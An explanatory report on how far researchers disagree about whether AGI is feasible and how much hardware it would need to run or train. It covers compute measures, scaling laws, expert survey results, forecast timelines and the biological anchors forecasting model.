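# How far researchers disagree about whether AGI is feasible, and whether it could need little hardware

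## What AGI, compute and hardware-light mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a system soon, and at least as widely about how much computing hardware it would need. Some expect a single gaming graphics card to be enough, while others think AGI would need more computing power than any data centre now foreseeable could provide. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much calculation the human brain performs, and partly because they use the same words for different things. One forecaster estimates the hardware needed to run a finished system, while another estimates the hardware needed to create it. Similarly, one uses "AGI" for a system that passes an exam, and another for a system that does original physics.

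Hardware-light AGI is AGI that can run on hardware an individual or a small organisation could own. A stronger version of the idea is that the same hardware could also train the system from scratch.

### Measuring computation

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measure the total amount of calculation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a machine's speed. The numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, more than 10²³ FLOP.

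The RTX 5090, a top gaming card from the chipmaker Nvidia, is at the small end of the scale. The hardware comparison site Codesota (2026) lists it at 209.5 trillion operations per second, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, with 32 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 575 watts. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 data-centre chip that the industry uses as a standard reference, runs at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It cost $34,000 at release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and training. Both speeds are for numbers stored in 16 bits. Speeds are comparable only at the same precision, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers.

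Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or seven million RTX 5090s. An August estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* was lower, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a capital cost of $35.8 billion and 946 megawatts of power for the computers. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

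Training runs have grown to fill such buildings. GPT-1, the language model that OpenAI released in 2018, took 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) to train, according to a *New York Times* count cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, according to Our World in Data, a publisher of research statistics. Dividing these totals by the speed of a given machine shows roughly how long it would take to do the same training.

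| Hardware | FLOP/s (16-bit) | GPT-1 (1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | GPT-6 Astra (9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1 day | 15,000 years | 140,000 years |
| One hundred H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ | 3 minutes | 32 years | 300 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | a hundredth of a second | 19 hours | 7 days |

These times are underestimates, because they assume that every chip runs at its theoretical peak, which real training runs never reach, and ignore that a large model would not fit in one card's memory. Even so, a hobbyist can now do in a weekend the amount of computation used to train GPT-1, but nowhere near the amount used for GPT-6 Astra.

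The totals are rough because most companies keep them secret. Epoch AI estimates them by counting the operations a model of known design must have needed, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives error margins ranging from a factor of 3 in either direction for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative. About half of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable, including many of the newest, have no figure.

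One company, Anthropic, recently disclosed figures for its training compute, and they were lower than outsiders expected. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total covers every stage of training, as backslashN pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, added that Anthropic's very largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". The record-holding run is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a leading model needs.

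### How developers train and run a language model

A large language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the model an enormous amount of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program works out which small change to each weight would have raised the probability of the token that actually came next, and makes that change. It repeats this trillions of times.

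This guessing game is scored by the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a loss of 1.39. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is then 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Good prediction also helps compress text, because a program can store an expected word in very few bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence this training produces.

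The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage where a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning is the current paradigm, or basic kind of learning algorithm. Several of the disputes about hardware depend on whether a different paradigm exists that would need far less of it.

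Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time somebody runs it. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference at about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Inference takes less compute per token, but its total keeps growing as long as people use the model.

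### Possible, cheap to run, cheap to train

People who argue about "how much compute AGI needs" often conflate three separate questions: whether AGI is possible, how much compute it would take to run, and how much it would take to train from scratch.

A language model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, occupies 15 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 5090 graphics card. Generating each token takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, and the card can do enough arithmetic for thousands of tokens a second. Reading the weights from memory limits it to about a hundred, which is still faster than anyone reads. Training the model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same card about 270 years. Such a model is not generally considered AGI, but it shows how someone can consistently hold that AGI would need little hardware to run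 and a great deal to train.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. The small model may need little compute to run and even fairly little to train, but only because somebody has already trained the large one. The term "from scratch" excludes this kind of help.

The gap between the compute needed to train a system and to run it could be smaller in some paradigms. A year of non-stop output from the example model, at ten tokens a second, takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so training takes as much compute as 95,000 such years. A human brain works at much the same rate throughout life, so twenty years of growing up take only about twenty times as much computation as one year of adult work. If an artificial system could learn as people do, hardware good enough to run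 it might also be good enough to train it. The stronger claim about hardware-light AGI depends mostly on whether a system could learn this way.

Some people doubt that AGI will ever exist because they believe running it would take an absurd amount of hardware and electricity. Showing that it could run on little of either would remove that objection, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that no computer program can be intelligent in the relevant sense, however large the machine.

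An estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run an AGI means little unless it states how fast the AGI thinks, since a machine a tenth as fast can run the same program at a tenth of the pace if its memory can hold it. The estimate should also state whether it concerns the first AGI, which may be very inefficient, or a version that engineers have spent some years refining. Published totals for training cover the compute used to make one model and leave out the experiments that taught its developers how to make it, which can use a lot of hardware. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month, and companies use capacity like this for experiments as well as final runs. Training an AGI by a known method might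 take little compute even if finding the method took a lot.

### What counts as AGI

The phrase "essentially all the intellectual work people can do" can be interpreted in different ways, and the estimate depends on the interpretation. Some definitions count a system as AGI once it passes a fixed set of exams and practical tasks. Everybody can then agree on whether a system has passed, but developers can train towards the test. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that models tuned to do well on benchmarks may not do equally well in real use, although its author also sees some real generalisation.

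A much higher bar is the ability to invent new science and technology at the level of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and did fundamental work on quantum mechanics and computer design. No list of questions with known answers can measure this ability, because it consists of figuring out things nobody yet knows.

Meeting a more demanding definition of AGI may not take more compute. Someone who expects larger versions of today's language models to pass a fixed test can extend the present trend, and will predict that a very large machine is needed. But anyone who thinks that no language model of any size would do von Neumann's work has to suppose that researchers will find a different learning algorithm. We can't infer from the trend in language models how much compute that algorithm would use, and it could be far less. So a person can consistently give a huge estimate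 for passing the test and a small one for doing original science. For the same reason, a small model that passed a fixed test would not show that small hardware is enough for original science.

### Scaling laws, and what a better algorithm does to them

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes as developers put more compute into training. For pretraining loss, a simple version is

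L(C) = L₀ + k · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that would remain however much compute one spent (text is never wholly predictable), and k and α are constants that researchers find by experiment. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left. To halve the removable loss, a developer needs 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. If both axes of a graph go up in powers of ten, the removable loss falls along a gently sloping straight line.

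Such a curve makes progress predictable but expensive, and developers have been willing to pay for it. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The curve has limits as a forecast of AGI. Kaplan notes that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not account for reinforcement learning, and no formula gives the loss at which a system could do all human intellectual work.

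If a better algorithm needs only a quarter of the compute to reach any given loss, the curve shifts to the left by a factor of four, and 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what used to take 4 × 10²⁴. That factor is the method's compute-equivalent gain. Multiplying it by the compute actually used gives what Epoch AI and others call effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the general term for how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Better training data can also shift the curve. As gains accumulate, later developers can match an old model with a fraction of the compute it originally needed. This is catch-up progress, which differs from reaching a new capability first.

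Some methods tilt the line, so the gain grows with the size of the training run. These are called scale-dependent improvements. In the formula, raising the exponent from α to β makes the gain grow in proportion to C^(β/α − 1). With α at 0.05 and β at 0.06, a method that saves a factor of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP saves a factor of 8 at 10²³ and about 32 at 10²⁶. A tilt therefore mostly helps the owner of Colossus 2, whereas a parallel shift helps the owner of a gaming card just as much.

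Human researchers have found most of these improvements so far. If AI systems started finding them, and each improvement made the systems better at finding the next, the result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms at a self-sustaining, accelerating pace while hardware stays fixed.

### Who could build it

How many people could build AGI depends on how much compute it needs. If training takes a data centre with the power demand of a city, only a few companies and governments will build it, and regulators can find them. If a hundred H100s are enough, many more groups could build it. By Epoch AI's count, the top five designers had sold some 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, enough for 200,000 clusters that size. If one gaming card is enough, nobody could keep track of the builders. Existing rules tend to assume that training needs a lot of compute.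 California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish now says that threshold would miss some capable models, and Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead, IT之家 reported. backslashN concluded that international agreements built on monitoring large clusters may already be in trouble. The compute required to run AGI also matters, even if training still takes a large cluster, because anyone who obtains a copy of a finished system's weights needs only enough hardware to run it.

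## How far researchers disagree about whether AGI is feasible

In most surveys, the typical AI researcher expects somebody to build AGI eventually. Researchers disagree much more about when, with forecasts ranging from next year to the next century. Hardly anyone has surveyed them about how much hardware AGI would need.

### The 76% result

The figure that sceptics quote most often, which seems to show that researchers think AGI infeasible, comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). AAAI surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, released in March 2025, and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate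 research, and about a fifth were students.

The press sometimes reported this survey result as a verdict on AGI itself. *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) appeared under a headline claiming that 76% of AI researchers called AGI an "unrealistic goal". TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* was closer to the survey question, which was about only one route to AGI, scaling current systems. Someone who expects a new learning algorithm within a few years would answer "very unlikely", and so would someone who thinks no machine will ever be intelligent.

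Other parts of the AAAI report suggest that many respondents who doubted the current method favoured a different one. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The report's chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies identifies "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance.

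The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose AI with bodies. If a similar share chose the AGI theme, about 150 to 260 people answered the question, and they were interested enough in AGI to pick it.

### Larger surveys

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They invited about 99,500 researchers who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Some who disagreed may still think AGI is feasible but expect governments to ban it or investors to stop funding it. Anyone who thinks AGI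 is impossible should also have disagreed, so 24% is a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who hold that view. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers for dates since 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a journal two years later. One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, if science continued without disruption. Each of the 1,714 people who answered it gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches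 a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

A year earlier, a similar survey of 738 people had put the 50% date at 2060. The forecast moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The milestone covers physical work, so a system that could do only intellectual work might come sooner.

The newest large source of dates forecast by experts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Panellists spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

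In April and May 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

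The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, experts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The experts' dated estimates assume that the panel agrees this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers them to roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the probability passes 50% in the late 2050s.

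Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports an older and smaller poll of 231 experts, taken in autumn 2023. Of these experts, 45% thought it likely and 49% thought it unlikely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI exists.

### Forecasts from the autumn of 2026

The latest forecasts come from individuals and small groups, and most give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

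In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, the group (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It moved its forecasts earlier because of a new estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

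*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed a severe test of whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person typically can.

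Forecasters on the public site Metaculus expected AGI later. In March 2026, the site's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had about 1,800 forecasters and an estimate of September 2032.

Some people think all these dates are far too early. One critic puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand, arguing that current systems learn far too slowly and inefficiently. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gets its estimate by multiplying the probabilities of steps that would all have to succeed. Ten steps with a 60% chance each, for example, give a total of 0.6%. The method depends on every step being necessary. A commenter challenged one step, to which the essay gives 40%, that of inventing training methods that don't need long sequences of experience. The commenter pointed out that people learn most physical skills within ten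 years, so an AI that learned like a person would have time to do so before 2043.

| Source | Date of forecast | What is forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
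| Metaculus | March 2026 | First general AI system announced | September 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |

### Definitions and wording

Most of these people are forecasting different events. An AI that replaces AI researchers might still be poor at law or medicine. Legg's milestone requires the abilities of an ordinary person, while Hassabis's proposed test requires those of Einstein. The expert panel's date is later partly because the system must be on sale, affordable and widely recognised as AGI. Some people who give different dates could therefore agree about what will happen in each year.

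Wording alone can also shift the answers by more than a decade. Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents into two groups. They gave one group probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other group years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Because the split was random, the wording is the obvious explanation for the gap.

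A still larger gap appeared when they asked about jobs instead of tasks. The 774 people who answered that version put even odds on the full automation of all occupations by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for all tasks. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ, but they note that respondents to the jobs question first had to think about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. Someone citing the survey for the view of AI researchers could therefore quote either 2047 or 2116.

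Estimates of very small probabilities are even less reliable. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds of one in some number, and given examples of unlikely events, it was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This is a reason to be wary of the exact figure when somebody puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at less than one in a thousand, though the estimate still shows that they are sceptical.

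Reporting can add further confusion. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked which scenario would best match reality. The institute first presented the answers as the probabilities that each scenario would happen, but a scenario can be the closest of the three without coming true as described. After a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to correct the report.

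### Who answers, and who employs them

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the volunteers in an AI forecasting survey as, roughly, junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives their definition of it as AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The volunteers' median is 17 years earlier than the median Grace and colleagues found among published researchers. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because people who volunteer for such a survey tend to have strong views on the subject, although the volunteers also answered later and didn't have to consider physical work.

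Published researchers may be a skewed sample too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the AI Impacts survey leaned towards an alarmist perspective. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring about who took part but doesn't remove the effects of wording. Background also mattered in all three of their surveys, with researchers who had undergraduate degrees from Asia expecting machines to do every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

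The effect of employers on researchers' views is harder to measure. Leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates for AGI, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that most experts expect much slower progress than those leaders do. Company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate because they need investors, but they also see new models before anyone else. The large surveys mostly reach people at universities and research organisations, who made up 77% of respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. Enthusiasm varies within industry too. In the same survey, 7% of researchers at firms named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 4% elsewhere.

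### The disagreement that remains

LEAP gives the best indication of how much experts disagree when they answer the same question. About half of the variation in its forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If all the experts had given the same range of dates, none of the variation would have come from disagreement. Experts therefore still disagree a great deal after reading the same definition.

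The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project is also too large for definitions alone to explain. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while the LEAP panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's extra conditions and the evidence that appeared between May and November explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. The critic who gives less than one chance in a thousand by 2032 is further away still, by a factor of at least 350. Part of that gap may come from definitions, since the critic doesn't count a large collection of skills as general intelligence unless the system can also learn new ones quickly.

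The accuracy of recent AI forecasts offers some evidence on whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

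LEAP's own record fits this pattern. Its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed.

In spring 2026, the panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

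Experts have changed their minds only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the ratings that 264 experts and superforecasters gave AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

The volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 were better at forecasting benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. This makes the later dates in expert surveys less credible, since the respondents who gave them have tended to underestimate progress. It is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2028, since good benchmark scores may not carry over to real work.

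### How much compute forecasters expect

None of these large surveys included a question about how much compute AGI would need, although some of their questions contain assumptions about it. For example, Grace and colleagues counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year. That definition allows for the use of the world's largest data centres.

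The Forecasting Research Institute's limit on running costs is stricter. If a professional costs $50 an hour, the AI may cost up to $250 an hour. An H100 chip bought for $34,000 and used for four years costs about a dollar an hour, leaving aside electricity and the building. An AI working at human speed could then use at most about 250 of these chips, or 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The limit would allow more hardware if the professional were paid more or the chips were cheaper. The experts' median date of 2050 is therefore for an AGI that is fairly economical to run, and they might expect a less economical one earlier.

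Some forecasting models include compute explicitly. One family, known as biological anchors, uses the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI requires, and then estimates when somebody will be able to afford it. Its median date is 2052, according to a review of forecasting models that Grace and colleagues summarise. Across these models, the choice of starting point affects the date more than any measurement of hardware does. Forecasts for simulating an entire brain have a median of 2064, and a model that counts the insights still needed puts AGI after the year 3000.

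The most direct estimate comes from another Metaculus question. In January 2023, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, cited its median as 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which covers only running an AGI. At 16-bit precision, that is about 300 H100s, which would cost about $10 million at their release price, or 1,400 RTX 5090 gaming cards. A medium-sized company could afford that, but few individuals could.

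The figure is almost four years old and predates GPT-4. Grace and colleagues report that between 2023 and 2025, Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI from 2039 to 2031, so they may well have changed their minds about hardware too. Someone who believes that a single gaming card is enough differs from the median forecast of January 2023 by a factor of about 1,000.

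## The view that AGI will come from very large computers

Many people who expect AGI soon think it will come from today's methods, run on much larger computers. They expect the first AGI to be a large language model or something closely related, and think training it will require one of the biggest data centres in the world. This view is compatible with later versions running on far less hardware.

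### The argument from scale

In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) presented the case as a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic. The believer's main argument was that benchmark performance had improved consistently while training compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, and that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. The believer saw no reason for this trend to stop between mediocre and advanced reasoning. GPT-4 could also be scaled up another 10,000-fold before the cost reached 1% of world output.

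The history of AI also supports this view. For decades, researchers built human knowledge, such as rules of grammar or principles of chess, into programs by hand. Programs that relied on more search or more learning usually overtook these hand-built ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called this "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that researchers had proposed many of the algorithms behind deep learning decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive. A good method may therefore seem useless until researchers can run it on a larger computer.

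Believers also point to biology. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Evolution may have produced human intelligence largely by enlarging a design that already worked, although the neuron count doesn't rule out that the design changed too.

Finally, nobody has developed a cheaper alternative, despite the enormous rewards for doing so. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. A company that could get the same results from a hundredth of the hardware could save billions, or use the hardware it had to pull far ahead of its competitors. The lack of an alternative is good evidence that no such method is easy to find, but weaker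 evidence that none exists, because companies have put most of their money into the existing approach.

Patel's sceptic replies that there will not be enough text to train on. The sceptic estimates that a model that could reliably write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training and about 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available. The believer expects models to make up the shortfall by generating their own training data. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever worked and raise the success rate. In 2023, the sceptic could still say that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

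### How a compute-centred forecast works

If compute drives progress, the date of AGI depends on when somebody can afford enough compute. The best-known biological anchors forecast is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on impact, TAI doesn't quite match AGI.

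Cotra first estimated the training compute required with the algorithms of 2020. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There are several ways to count this, so she used six estimates, or anchors, and weighted each one. Epoch AI summarised them as follows.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
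|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
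| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model learning to predict words gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a research project may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, so each lesson takes far more computation. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

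Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year.

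The date follows from dividing one logarithm by another:

years = log(R / A) / log(g)

where R is the compute required, A is the compute of the largest run at the start, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. In 2020, the largest language model, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. If AGI needs 10³⁵, developers have twelve orders of magnitude to cover, and at 2.5-fold a year that takes 31 years. The full model used probability distributions and limits on each trend, but came to much the same answer. It gave transformative AI about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra chose 2050 as the median.

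### The input that turned out wrong

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared these assumptions with what had happened since. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, and so had largely foreseen the boom in data centres. A smaller error was that the report ignored the lengthening of training runs. The biggest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%, a tripling every year.

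Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, to estimate algorithmic progress. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

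The formula above shows how much this one number matters.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 31 years | 2051 |
| The same, with threefold algorithmic progress | 5.6-fold | 16 years | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's figures for all inputs | 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 |

Alexander puts Cotra's expected growth somewhat higher, at 3.6-fold a year, which would give a date of about 2042. Tom Davidson's more elaborate 2023 model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

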